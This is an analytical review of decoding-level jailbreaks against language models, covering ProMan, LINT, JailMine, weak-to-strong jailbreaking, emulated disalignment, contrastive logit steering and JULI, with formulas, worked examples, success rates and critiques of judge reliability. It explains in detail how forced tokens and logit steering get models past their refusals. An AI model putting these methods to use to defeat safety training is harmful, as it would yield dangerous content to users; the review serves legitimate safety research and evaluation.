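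Prompt-based jailbreaks can also appear less effective than they are, because researchers often test them with greedy decoding, which gives only one answer per prompt. One set of adversarial prompts broke Qwen 3 on 13.3% of requests under greedy decoding, but BOA's search found harmful answers for 46.9% with the same prompts. For another set on Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 25.0% to 39.1%. Failure under greedy decoding is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will fail when a service samples its answers.

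One defence, latent adversarial training, held up well. This 2024 method trains a model to behave safely while the trainer disturbs its internal values. Under the default setting, BOA found no harmful answers from a model trained this way. Under top-k, it found them for 3 of 128 prompts (2.34%), compared with more than 90% for ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. Lin and colleagues conclude that the defence works at different depths of the answer, and the result is some of the best evidence that a refusal can survive a change of decoding rule. But BOA could choose only from the few tokens that top-k allowed, while someone who runs the model can force any token at any position.

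### Forcing an opening and reversing words

Attacks that force tokens use this freedom. Three such attacks from 2023 and 2024 differ mainly in how they choose the tokens. Their published tests cover models from before 2025, so the success rates don't show how current models would fare. The Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 results above are newer, but they cover changes to sampling settings, not forced tokens.

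The simplest of the three is ProMan, short for probability manipulation and also known as enforced decoding or EnDec. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models*, write it as

z′ = z + δ · m(t),

where z holds the logits for the next token, and m(t) is 1 for the chosen token t and 0 for every other token. This is the same operation as a logit bias on one token. In the three-token example, a δ of 20 would make the odds of "Sure" against "I" about 24 million to 1. ProMan uses a δ large enough to make the choice practically certain.

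ProMan forces chosen tokens at points the attacker decides in advance, without a search or a second model. It first forces a fixed affirmative opening. The model then writes normally, but whenever it is about to produce a word from a short list of negative words, ProMan forces an opposite word instead. For example, if a model trained to refuse questions about baking began with "Sure" and was then about to write that baking at home is "unsafe", the attack would make it write "safe".

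The researchers tested ProMan on AdvBench with four open-weight models of 6 to 7 billion parameters. They measured success both by the absence of negative words and by another language model's judgment. By the second measure, ProMan succeeded on 69% to 91% of requests. Asking for the same opening in the prompt succeeded on 24% to 87%, because the models did not always follow the instruction.

Tests that removed one part of the attack at a time show how misleading it can be to measure success by the absence of negative words. On a community version of Llama 2, reversing negative words without forcing an opening scored 92% by that measure, but only 30% when the other model scored the answers. Reversing words can also make an answer false. In one of the paper's examples, the reversal may have kept the model writing, but it turned a correct statement that something is illegal into a claim that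 it is legal.

### Choosing tokens by the sentences they lead to

A fixed list of words can't cover every way a model avoids a question. *Make Them Spill the Beans!* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes LINT, an attack that chooses a token based on the sentence that would follow it. Wherever the model refuses, LINT takes up to 1,000 of the highest-ranked candidates for the next token and has the target model write one sentence from each.

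A second model then ranks the sentences. It is an entailment model, which estimates how strongly one text supports a statement. Here the statement is that the speaker is explaining what the question asks for. The model trained to refuse baking questions might offer these three sentences:

- "I can't help with baking."
- "It is important to eat a balanced diet."
- "First, weigh the flour."

A filter for refusal phrases would remove the first sentence but accept the second, which doesn't answer the question. The entailment model should rank the third highest. LINT forces the token that leads to that sentence, and the target model then finishes the answer.

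The model may still switch to harmless text later in its answer. LINT looks for the earliest sentence where everything before it is harmful and everything from it onwards is harmless, using the target model itself to classify the text in a separate conversation. LINT then cuts the answer at that sentence and repeats the selection there. On average, it intervened 2.4 to 3.0 times per answer, and the models then continued for 74 to 90 tokens without further intervention.

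The researchers tested LINT with 50 harmful questions on five general-purpose open-weight models. At least two researchers read each answer to check that it was relevant, complete and clear. LINT succeeded on 92% of the questions at the first attempt and on 98% within five attempts. These figures are more credible than figures from a keyword count, although the readers had also designed the attack.

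LINT's success depended on how it chose sentences. On Llama 2 70B, it succeeded on 47 of the 50 questions at the first attempt when it used an entailment model. With a toxicity classifier instead, it succeeded on 34, because a sentence such as "First, weigh the flour" can be harmless by itself and still begin the answer. With a filter that removed sentences containing negative words, it succeeded on 14.

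LINT also depends on seeing enough candidates. The tokens it forced usually ranked within the top 500. When the researchers limited it to the top five, it succeeded on only 4 of the 50 questions with Llama 2 70B, but on 33 when they supplied an affirmative opening. Three OpenAI models of the time also returned only the top five scores, and LINT succeeded on 23 to 38 questions with them without such an opening. Limiting the list of candidates is therefore an unreliable defence, since it protects a model only when the openings an attacker needs rank low.

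An attack may also fail for reasons unrelated to safety. On a version of Code Llama specialized in Python, LINT succeeded on 1 question at the first attempt. The model had mostly repeated itself. After the researchers added a repetition penalty, LINT succeeded on 30 questions.

### Forcing and suppressing together

JailMine, introduced in *Lockpicking LLMs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), forces the opening of an answer and then suppresses refusals for the next few tokens. The researchers first collected five open-weight models' refusals of harmful questions and compared the first ten tokens of each. Of these refusals, 99.19% fit one of four patterns, such as apologizing or claiming to be unable to help. This uniformity makes refusals easier to block at the start of an answer than later in it, where models in LINT's tests worded their refusals in many different ways.

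JailMine works in three steps:

1. The target model itself writes an affirmative opening that restates the request, after seeing a few examples of such openings. JailMine sets the logits of these tokens to plus infinity, one position after another, so that the model must produce them.
2. For the next few positions, JailMine sets the logits of known refusal tokens to minus infinity. It then picks a token at random from the highest-ranked ones that remain and forces that. Repeating this gives a large batch of different beginnings.
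3. A small neural network, trained on 1,000 earlier answers, ranks the beginnings by how likely they are to lead to a harmful answer. The target model completes them in that order until a judge model finds a harmful one.

JailMine samples candidate tokens at random after the opening and uses the small network to choose among them, rather than forcing tokens from a fixed list as ProMan does. If an answer turns harmless halfway through, JailMine discards it and tries another beginning, whereas LINT returns to the same answer.

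On AdvBench, JailMine succeeded on 90% to 98% of requests, depending on the model. The attack keeps generating answers to a request until the judge classifies one as harmful, so a judge that sometimes misclassifies harmless answers has many chances to inflate the success rate. Li and colleagues chose Llama Guard 2 as the judge because it rarely made this error in their comparison of six classifiers, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

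### Why an affirmative opening is often not enough

All three papers also tested their attacks without the later interventions. For ProMan and JailMine, the table below shows the success rate with only the affirmative opening. For LINT, it shows the rate when the attack forced only the first token, which it still chose by comparing sentences.

| Attack | Model | Opening only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
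| ProMan | Vicuna 7B | 81% | 91% |
| ProMan | ChatGLM2 6B | 84% | 87% |
| ProMan | Marcoroni 7B | 84% | 89% |
| ProMan | Llama 2 7B, community version | 64% | 69% |
| LINT | Llama 2 70B | 52% | 94% |
| JailMine | Llama 2 7B | 38% | 96% |
| JailMine | Llama 2 13B | 36% | 96% |
| JailMine | Gemma 7B | 76% | 90% |
| JailMine | Mistral 7B | 97% | 98% |
| JailMine | Llama 3 8B | 97% | 98% |

The table is useful for comparing the two columns within a row. The attacks used different requests and judges, so differences between their results may have causes other than the attacks themselves.

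A forced opening such as "Sure" can fail because the model can still change course later. If it had a 10% chance of doing so at the start of each new sentence, it would complete a ten-sentence answer only 35% of the time. This is consistent with LINT's records, in which the first intervention was mostly at the first token but later ones were spread fairly evenly over the answer. The model may also change course without refusing. In one of the paper's examples, it answers a question about money laundering by explaining how to wash clothes.

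A short opening also constrains the rest of the response less than a long one, since almost anything can follow "Sure" but fewer continuations fit naturally after a sentence that restates the request. When the ProMan researchers shortened their opening to "Sure", the success rate fell from 87% to 56% on ChatGLM2 and from 69% to 33% on the community version of Llama 2. On the other two models, it fell by only about six percentage points.

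This is very probably the source of the 33% that Zhao and colleagues cite for forcing "Sure" on Llama 2. The exact figure is 33.27%, and their description of the cited attack matches ProMan. LINT's closest result is the 52% in the table, where the attack could choose any first token. The 33% comes from a community version of Llama 2, not Meta's own chat model, and the attack also reversed negative words later in the answer. Forcing "Sure" alone might therefore have worked even less often on that model.

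How well a forced opening works also depends heavily on the model, and an ordinary safety test doesn't reveal the difference. In the JailMine experiments, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 0% of the AdvBench requests when there was no attack, and Llama 3 8B to 1%. With a forced opening, the rates rose to 38% and 97%. Suppressing refusal tokens and ranking the results, without a forced opening, produced harmful answers to 17% of the requests on Llama 2 and 95% on Llama 3.

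Repeated attempts may account for part of these high rates, since an attacker who can recognize a useful answer needs only one. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues placed an affirmative opening after each question and generated ten answers per question. Counting each answer separately, 9% were harmful for Llama 2 7B and 42% for Llama 3 8B. If the ten answers were independent, a 9% rate would produce at least one harmful answer about 61% of the time, and a 42% rate more than 99% of the time. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so the real figures would be lower.

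## Steering a large model with small ones

ProMan, LINT and JailMine force tokens that come from a list, a ranking or a search. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking, which Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, instead uses two small models, one that refuses harmful requests and one that answers them. At every token, the attacker shifts the scores of a much larger model by the difference between the two small models' scores.

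Further training on harmful examples can remove a model's refusals, but it takes far more computing power for a model with 70 billion parameters than for one with 7 billion. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking needs less hardware because it trains only the small model this way and leaves the large model's parameters unchanged.

### Multiplying by a ratio

For each possible next token v, the attack computes

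p̃(v) = (1/Z) · p_large(v) · [ p_unsafe(v) / p_safe(v) ]^α.

All three models see the same request and the same answer so far. Z makes the new probabilities add up to one, and the exponent α sets how strongly the small models count. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log p̃(v) = log p_large(v) + α · [ log p_unsafe(v) − log p_safe(v) ] − log Z.

The term with α works like a logit bias, except that the small models supply a new value for every token at every position. Before this attack, a 2021 method called DExperts used the same arithmetic to make text less toxic.

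Suppose that an answer can begin only with "I", which leads to a refusal, or "Sure", and that α is 1.

| Token | Large model | Small safe model | Small unsafe model | Unsafe ÷ safe | Large × ratio | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.053 | 0.10 |
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.475 | 0.90 |

The odds are 9 to 1 for refusal in the small safe model and 19 to 1 for compliance in the small unsafe model, so the ratio multiplies the odds of "Sure" by 9 × 19 = 171. This changes the large model's odds of "Sure" from 1 to 19 into 9 to 1. An α of 0.5 would multiply the odds by about 13 and leave the probability of "Sure" at 0.41, while an α of 1.5 would raise it to 0.99.

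Once the answer is under way, the small models have less effect. Suppose the request was for a bread recipe and the next word is "flour" or "water". If both small models give "flour" 0.60 and "water" 0.40, both ratios are 1. Raising 1 to any power still gives 1, so the large model's probabilities don't change. If the unsafe model gives "flour" 0.58 instead, the large model's probability for "flour" only drops from, say, 0.80 to 0.79. Zhao and colleagues expect the effect to be this small through most of an answer because, in their KL curves, safe and unsafe models differ mainly at the start. The small models would then supply the opening and the large model the rest, which is why the researchers call the attack an automated form of prefill.

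The influence fades on average but may stay strong at some tokens. The work on later positions showed that alignment can still make a typical unsafe token 27 times less probable well into an answer. If the small safe model suppresses that token as strongly and the small unsafe model no longer does, the ratio for the token is about 27. The attack can therefore keep counteracting alignment late in an answer, which a forced opening can't do.

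The three models must share a vocabulary, and the attacker needs their probabilities for every token in it. Running two 7B models alongside a 70B model adds about 20% to the computation.

### Results on Llama 2

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' results on AdvBench. They tried three small unsafe models: a 7B model fine-tuned on harmful answers, the 7B base model with no safety training, and a pruned 1.3B model.

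| Target | Small unsafe model | Attack success rate | GPT-4 harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | No attack | 1.3% | 1.05 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7B base | 39.8% | 3.44 |
| Llama 2 13B | 7B fine-tuned | 99.4% | 3.84 |
| Llama 2 70B | No attack | 0.2% | 1.00 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7B base | 35.7% | 3.36 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.3B | 74.0% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 7B fine-tuned | 99.2% | 4.07 |

Success here again means an answer without refusal phrases, and the two rows for the base model show that this measure can be badly misleading. On the 13B model, if GPT-4 had given every success the top rating of 5 and every failure a 1, the average would have been 2.6. The actual average was 3.44, so many answers counted as failures must have been harmful. GPT-4 rated a random 30% of the answers, a sample too large for chance to explain the gap. The attack with an untrained base model is therefore stronger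 than its 39.8% success rate suggests. Looser sampling had the opposite problem on the same target, with high success rates but low ratings.

The attack's success rate also exceeded 99% on Vicuna 13B, Baichuan 2 13B and InternLM 20B, but these models complied with 85.0%, 67.7% and 92.1% of the requests without any attack, so the Llama 2 results are better evidence. With the system prompt in place, the attack still succeeded on Llama 2 between 96.5% and 98.5% of the time, whereas looser sampling had failed completely. The brief defensive training that weakened the sampling attack reduced this attack's success rate by only 5 to 10 points.

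All these models date from 2023, and later tests on newer ones have been less favourable to the attack.

### What the large model contributes

The fine-tuned 7B model answered 96.5% of the AdvBench requests by itself, so an attacker who has it benefits from steering the large model only if the large model writes better answers.

Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence that the large model adds to the harm. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the small unsafe model's answers at 3.47, compared with 3.84 for the attacked 13B model and 4.07 for the attacked 70B model. But these attacks used an α above 1, which exaggerates the difference between the small models, and the researchers suspect that this amplifies harm. Their fine-tuning comparison also suggests this. A separate scoring model rated the 13B model's MaliciousInstruct answers at 3.47 after direct fine-tuning and 4.29 under the attack. Extra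 knowledge can hardly explain that gap, because both sets of answers draw on the same 13B model. The rise from 13B to 70B, at the same α, is better evidence that size contributes, but it is small.

The other evidence is that the attacked models' answers differ in wording from the small model's. BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for the 13B model and 0.16 for the 70B model on AdvBench. These low scores rule out plain copying, but they don't show that the answers contain more than the small model's, since two random answers from one model can also share few phrases.

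Mathematics is a better test because answers are right or wrong. Lu, Guo and Kong (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration*, attacked a version of Llama 3.1 70B that other researchers had trained to refuse mathematics questions. Their small models were the ordinary 8B version and an 8B version trained to refuse in the same way. They used 300 school word problems from GSM8K and 300 competition problems from each of three difficulty levels of MATH. The table shows the percentage of all problems that each model answered correctly, with a range for the three values of α they tried.

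| Model | GSM8K | MATH level 1 | MATH level 3 | MATH level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B model alone | 85 | 61 | 37 | 10 |
| 70B model under weak-to-strong | 81–86 | 69–72 | 46–51 | 11–15 |
| 70B model not trained to refuse | about 89 | 70 | 52 | 22 |

At levels 1 and 3, the attacked model did clearly better than the small model and about as well as the original 70B model. Lu and colleagues applied the ratio only near the start of each answer, so the large model wrote most of the solution without steering, which is direct evidence that it contributes its own ability. The gain almost disappeared at level 5, where some long solutions ran into the length limit and counted as failures. On GSM8K, the small model was already so close to the large one that there was little room for improvement.

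The test favored the attack in one respect, because the same researchers had trained the large and small models to refuse the same subject. The small pair therefore probably captured the large model's refusals unusually well, which attackers who use small models trained by others can't count on.

### Reversing alignment without training

Emulated disalignment applies similar arithmetic to two published versions of one model and needs no training at all. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Emulated Disalignment*, start from the usual mathematical account of alignment, in which training raises a reward r while keeping the model close to its base version. The best solution to that problem has a known form:

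p_align(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(r(y)),

where y is a whole answer and ∝ means "proportional to". Rearranging it gives r(y) = log [ p_align(y) / p_base(y) ] plus a constant. Anyone who has both versions can therefore recover the reward that separates them. If the aligned version is safe, this reward is low for harmful answers. The attacker turns it round and asks for the model that would result from training the base version to make the reward as low as possible:

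p_ED(y) ∝ p_base(y) · exp(−α · r(y)) = p_base(y)^(α+1) / p_align(y)^α.

The formula is exact for whole answers, but a language model writes one token at a time. The method therefore applies the formula to each token separately, which is an approximation. The result has the same form as weak-to-strong jailbreaking, with the base version replacing both the large model and the small unsafe one.

According to the paper's subtitle, safety alignment may backfire. The more firmly the aligned version refuses, the further its reversal moves the base version towards compliance. For example, if α is 1 and the base version gives "Sure" a probability of 0.70, with the rest going to a refusal, the formula raises that 0.70 to 0.89 when a weakly aligned version gives "Sure" 0.40, and to 0.99 when a strongly aligned version gives it 0.05.

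Zhou and colleagues tested four model families, each at 7 billion parameters, on 1,200 requests from three collections, half harmful and half harmless. Two automatic classifiers judged the answers. The table gives the average percentage of harmful answers. In every column, the version that wrote the answers, whether base or aligned, had a system prompt telling it to be malicious. The third column contrasts the base version with itself under a benign prompt.

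| Family | Aligned version | Base version | Base version, two prompts contrasted | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 26.4 | 32.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.1 | 21.3 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 11.1 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 9.0 | 27.4 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

According to the abstract, the method doubles the harmfulness of base models, but only Alpaca's rate doubled. The other models' rates rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. For Llama 1 and Alpaca, contrasting two prompts on the base version alone produced more than half of the increase, so the aligned version was useful but not essential.

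These rates also measure more than compliance with harmful requests. On one set of harmless requests, a classifier flagged 5.3% of answers from the Llama 2 base model and 23.5% of those produced under the attack. Zhou and colleagues explain that once a few harmful tokens appear, the rest of the answer continues from them.

To test the backfire claim that stronger alignment creates greater potential for harm, the researchers trained a series of models with increasingly strong alignment and reversed each one. They also trained models directly to be harmful. Over most of the range, reversing a safer model produced a more harmful one, and reversal even outperformed direct training at producing harmful output. For the most strongly aligned models, however, reversal was much less effective than direct training and produced short answers with little content. The researchers suspect that the token-by-token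 approximation is the cause. The backfire claim therefore has a limit, though a smaller α recovered some of the effect.

An attacker who has the base version of an aligned model can already get harmful text from it, and emulated disalignment makes that text more harmful. The base version generates the answer, so the attack doesn't break the aligned model in the usual sense.

### Alignment as a forecasting error

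The derivation of emulated disalignment explains why the probability ratio between two versions of one model carries information about safety training, but not why a ratio taken from small models should correct a different, larger one. Lu and colleagues treat this second question as a problem of combining forecasts.

The attack tries to predict the next token that a large model would have produced before safety alignment. The large aligned model predicts text well but is biased towards refusal. A small unaligned model predicts less well but lacks this bias, and a small aligned model approximates the large model's predictions. The difference between the two small models' predictions therefore estimates the bias, which the attacker can remove from the large model's predictions.

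The theory rests on two assumptions:

- The small unaligned model is calibrated. Among the tokens to which it gives a probability of 0.3, for example, 30% turn out to be the token that the model before alignment would produce.
- The small aligned model is right on average about the large one. Over all the cases in which the small unaligned model makes a given forecast, its prediction equals the large model's average forecast.

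Lu and colleagues then look for the rule with the largest guaranteed improvement. The answer depends on how one penalises a bad forecast. Under cross-entropy, the penalty that language models are usually trained on, the best rule multiplies the large model's probability by the ratio of the small ones. This is weak-to-strong jailbreaking with an α of 1. Under a squared-error penalty, the best rule adds the difference instead:

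p̃(v) = p_large(v) + p_unaligned(v) − p_aligned(v),

with a correction if any result is negative. In the worked case, this gives "Sure" 0.05 + 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.90, the same as multiplication.

The two rules give very different results for rare tokens. If a nonsensical token has a probability of 0.0001 in the large model, 0.00001 in the small aligned model and 0.005 in the small unaligned one, multiplication raises the large model's probability 500-fold to 0.05 before normalising, so about one draw in twenty could produce nonsense. Addition raises it only to about 0.005. Lu and colleagues propose a hybrid that multiplies when the token is less probable in the small unaligned model than in the small aligned one, and adds when it is more probable.

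Under cross-entropy, the guaranteed improvement is the KL divergence of the small aligned model from the small unaligned one. It is about 2.0 in the worked case and zero when the small models agree, which matches the fading influence. (The theorem as printed has the two losses the wrong way round, but the proof gives this version.)

This theory explains the form of the formula well, but it explains the attack's best results less well. It gives no reason to set α above 1, as Zhao and colleagues did for their main results. It also calls for an unbiased small model, which suggests a base model, yet a model fine-tuned on harmful answers, which has its own bias, raised the success rate from 39.8% to 99.4%. Lu and colleagues describe their account as a modelling choice rather than a claim about what alignment is, and they prove that the guarantee weakens gradually as the assumptions fail.

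They also tested the rules on harmful requests, with 200 prompts each from HarmBench and StrongREJECT, another collection of forbidden requests. On GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, weak-to-strong jailbreaking and all the other earlier rules had success rates below 30%. Only the hybrid did better, and an attacker could have matched its success rate by using the small unaligned model alone, a 20B version of GPT-OSS with its refusals removed. The mathematics test measured whether the larger model made answers more accurate, but only for Llama.

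### One model under three system prompts

Zhou and colleagues' contrast between two prompts hinted that an attacker might not need a second model. Ratnakar and Vats (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, develop that idea into contrastive logit steering. They run the target model on the same request under three system prompts: a neutral one, one that lifts all restrictions, and one that demands refusal. With z for the logits under each prompt, the attack samples from

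z̃ = z_neutral + α · (z_unrestricted − z_restrictive).

The two contrasting prompts replace the small unsafe and safe models. This requires no fine-tuning and the vocabularies always match, but generating each token takes three runs of the full model. A negative α makes refusal more likely, so the same formula can also serve as a defence.

The researchers also force the answer to begin with "Sure". On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, they report success rates of 95% for Llama 3.1 8B and 90% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Every rate in that comparison is a multiple of 5%, which would be unlikely with 100 requests, so they may have tested fewer.

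The forced opening accounts for more of the success on some models than on others. Without steering (α = 0), the success rate on AdvBench was already 68.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 34% for Gemma 3 12B. A modest amount of steering raised Gemma's rate to 98%. Too much steering made the text less coherent, with ratings falling from 3.74 to 2.14 out of 5 at the highest setting.

Ratnakar and Vats conclude that refusal is built more deeply into some models than others. In Llama 3.1, the internal values for harmful and safe cases stayed close together until the last few layers, whereas in Qwen 2.5 they separated about 40% of the way through. They think this is why Qwen resisted better on AdvBench, where the attack's success rate never rose above 68.5%. But the attack succeeded against Qwen 90% of the time on JailbreakBench, at a lower steering strength, which doesn't look like resistance. The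 account of Llama also fits poorly with the finding that classifiers could tell harmful prompts from ordinary ones after the first few layers of other models. A model may well encode that a request is harmful in its early layers, even if this affects its response only in the later ones.

### A less favourable re-test

Most of the success rates so far come from the people who devised the attacks. Wang, Hu and Wagner ran weak-to-strong jailbreaking and emulated disalignment on four other open-weight models, as comparisons for their own attack. They had the opposite incentive, since low scores for these two attacks would make their own look better. The table shows their results on AdvBench as Harmful Info Scores, the grade out of 5 that emphasizes informative answers.

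| Target | No attack | Weak-to-strong | Emulated disalignment | LINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.04 | 0.56 | 1.84 | 2.22 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.21 | 0.44 | 2.99 | 2.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 1.26 | 3.02 | 2.25 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 2.14 | 2.62 | 0.60 | 3.13 |

A score of 1.26 on Llama 3 8B is a much weaker result than a 99% success rate, partly because the measure penalises vague answers and is generally strict. When the researchers checked it against 120 hand-marked answers, it averaged 1.88, while the ordinary harmfulness grade averaged 2.88.

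The measure can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also used the same public scoring model, and by its scores the attack worked less well in the re-test. Unattacked Llama 2 models scored almost the same in the two papers, 0.77 for the 70B model and 0.79 for the 7B one. Under weak-to-strong jailbreaking, Zhao and colleagues' 13B and 70B targets rose to 3.85 and 3.90, but Wang, Hu and Wagner's 7B target rose only to 1.87.

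The attack scored even lower on Llama 2 7B than on Llama 3 8B, so newer safety training doesn't explain this either. The 7B model must have had the knowledge, because LINT got much more informative answers out of it.

The choice of small models is a more likely cause. Wang, Hu and Wagner describe using a 1B model and a fine-tuned copy of it for Llama 3 8B, whereas Zhao and colleagues got their best results with 7B models. When Zhao and colleagues used a 1.3B pair instead, their results on the 70B target were 25 percentage points lower.

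Size may matter less than whether the small safe model refuses in the same words as the large model. Suppose the large model gives "I" a probability of 0.95, "Sorry" 0.01 and "Sure" 0.04. The small safe model gives them 0.05, 0.85 and 0.10, and the small unsafe model gives them 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95. Multiplying by the ratio of unsafe to safe probabilities nearly eliminates "Sorry", which the large model was already unlikely to use, but only reduces "I" to 40% of its former weight. "Sure" ends up at 0.50 instead of 0.90. Such a mismatch could also have contributed to the poor results on GPT-OSS-120B, though neither team tested for it.

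Settings are another possible cause, because Wang, Hu and Wagner ran every rival attack with the defaults in its released code, and a default chosen for one model can be wrong for another. That might explain why emulated disalignment made Qwen's answers less informative than no attack. Zhou and colleagues had found that harmfulness rises with α, one of that attack's settings, up to a point and then falls.

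Emulated disalignment did much better than weak-to-strong jailbreaking on all three Llama models, but it had an advantage because its answers came from a base version without safety alignment. The difference was greatest on a Llama 3 8B model protected by circuit breakers, a 2024 training defence. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking scored 0.42, about the same as no attack, while emulated disalignment scored 3.36. The defended model only supplied the denominator of the formula, so making it safer didn't block the attack. Keeping the base version private might not stop the attack either, because Zhou and colleagues found that the Llama 1 base version worked about as well with Llama 2's aligned version as with its own. However, the attacker would then be limited to the older base model's knowledge.

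## Attacks on hosted models that return probabilities or only text

Steering with small models requires the target's probability for every token in its vocabulary, which hosted services don't provide. They return log probabilities for a few tokens at each position, or only text. JULI works with those few log probabilities, and BLINDBIAS, from September 2026, works with text alone. Both replace the pair of small models with one small trained network, and both need an interface that accepts the beginning of an answer and continues it. A provider can therefore stop them by not offering that feature, without changing the model.

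### A small network that corrects the scores

Wang, Hu and Wagner presented JULI, short for Jailbreaking Using LLM Introspection, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. At each position, a network called BiasNet reads the log probabilities that the target returns and computes a correction for every token:

log p̃(v) = log p(v) + B(v), where B = F(log p).

F is the network, and a softmax turns the corrected values back into probabilities. Weak-to-strong jailbreaking uses the same addition, but there B comes from two language models that take the request and the answer so far as input. BiasNet's only input is the list of log probabilities for one position. In the three-token example, the input would be −0.07, −3.07 and −4.07, and a correction of 4 for "Sure" and 0 for the others would raise the probability of "Sure" to 0.73. The attacker picks a token from the corrected probabilities,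 adds it to the answer and sends the longer answer back to get the log probabilities for the next position, so each token takes one call.

Google's Gemini returned only the five most likely tokens. JULI gives every other token a value well below that of the fifth, so in effect it chooses among five candidates. That can be enough to produce a harmful answer because most tokens of a harmful reference answer rank in the top five.

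BiasNet has less than 1% as many trainable parameters as its target, so it has little room to store harmful knowledge. To check this, the researchers trained a version that still read the target's log probabilities but chose each token from the network's output alone, whereas the full attack adds that output to the log probabilities. On Llama 3 8B, this version produced gibberish, with a Harmful Info Score of 0.78 out of 5, compared with 3.44 for the full attack and 0.39 for the unattacked model. The knowledge in a successful answer must therefore come mostly from the target.

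Over 100 answers, BiasNet barely changed the probabilities at most positions, and the large changes typically came at the beginnings of sentences. Those are natural points for a model to turn back towards a refusal, and BiasNet had apparently learned to make changes there even though it was trained only to reproduce harmful answers. The measurement shows only where BiasNet acts, so a model might not have refused at each of those points without it.

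In AdvBench tests where the open-weight targets' parameters were available, JULI scored between 3.44 and 3.73 on four models and beat every other attack the researchers ran. On MaliciousInstruct, emulated disalignment scored higher than JULI on both Llama 3 models.

### Results on Gemini

The table shows AdvBench results under the conditions of a hosted service that returns five log probabilities per position. The researchers imposed the same limits on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from 2024, for comparison. OpenAI language models assigned both grades. FlipAttack is a prompt-based jailbreak that disguises the request by reversing its text.

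| Target | Attack | Harmfulness grade | Harmful Info Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 1.02 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Short affirmative prefill | 1.91 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FlipAttack | 2.52 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | JULI | 4.19 | 3.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Short affirmative prefill | 2.09 | 1.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FlipAttack | 3.13 | 1.33 |
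| Gemini 2.5 Flash | JULI | 2.52 | 1.74 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 1.40 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | Short affirmative prefill | 1.48 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | FlipAttack | 2.87 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3 8B | JULI | 3.12 | 2.21 |

On Gemini 2.5 Pro, JULI's answers were more than twice as informative as those of the best rival, a lead of 1.81 in Harmful Info Score. The result on Flash is less clear, because the judge rated FlipAttack's answers more harmful, while JULI's were more informative by 0.41. That lead may not mean much. When the researchers repeated one part of JULI's preparation with five random seeds, its score on Llama 3 8B ranged from 2.30 to 2.82. A similar spread on Flash could erase JULI's lead there, but not its lead on Pro.

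Wang, Hu and Wagner attribute the higher score on Pro to the model's greater knowledge, since JULI draws on what the target knows. Their results on open-weight models don't support this. JULI's highest score there was 3.73, on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the smallest model, and it scored higher on the 3B version of Llama 3 than on the 8B version. A judge that rewards detail may give a small model's answers high scores even when the details are wrong. Two Gemini models are too few to show whether greater knowledge raises the score.

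The limits of a hosted interface weaken the attack. On Llama 3 8B, the score fell from 3.44 to 3.05 when the attacker did not know the model's parameters, and to 2.21 when only five log probabilities were available. This is an overall drop of about a third, though the researchers call the decrease insignificant.

BiasNet also works best on the model it was trained for. On the Llama 3 8B model, a network trained on the 3B model scored 1.00, compared with 3.05 for the 8B model's own network. On the 3B model, the network trained on the 8B model scored 1.19, compared with 2.18 for the 3B model's own network. Wang, Hu and Wagner describe this as good transferability, and the networks did transfer better on MaliciousInstruct. Still, an attacker would probably want to train a new network for each model, which would require log probabilities from that model.

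### How well automatic grades match human ones

Two of the JULI researchers marked 120 answers by hand, half from unattacked models and half from JULI, and compared their marks with three automatic measures. One comparison used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two markers give the same grade, corrected for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two markers agree on 60% of answers and would agree on 40% by chance, κ is 0.2 / 0.6, or about 0.33. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. The table also gives Pearson correlations, which show whether two sets of grades rise and fall together, even if one set is higher throughout.

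| Measure | Kappa with human marks | Correlation with human marks | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public scoring model | 0.02 | 0.46 | 3.22 |
| Harmfulness grade | 0.20 | 0.81 | 2.88 |
| Harmful Info Score | 0.53 | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| The other human marker | 0.56 | 0.88 | 1.48 |

The Harmful Info Score's kappa with human raters is almost as high as the raters' kappa with each other, while the usual harmfulness grade's is much lower. The two measures correlate with the human ratings almost equally well, so the usual grade ranks answers in roughly the right order but scores them too high.

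The two measures differ in level partly because their scales score refusals differently. A plain refusal gets about 1 on the harmfulness grade and about 0 on the Harmful Info Score, as the rows without an attack show for Gemini. If the human markers also gave refusals a 0, this gap alone would lower the kappa of the harmfulness grade.

A success rate usually counts the answers that pass some threshold, so a judge that marks too generously inflates published rates by counting failures as successes. Comparisons between attacks are safer if one judge graded them all, but they can still be misleading. The sample contained no FlipAttack answers, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, FlipAttack and JULI rank in opposite orders under the two grades.

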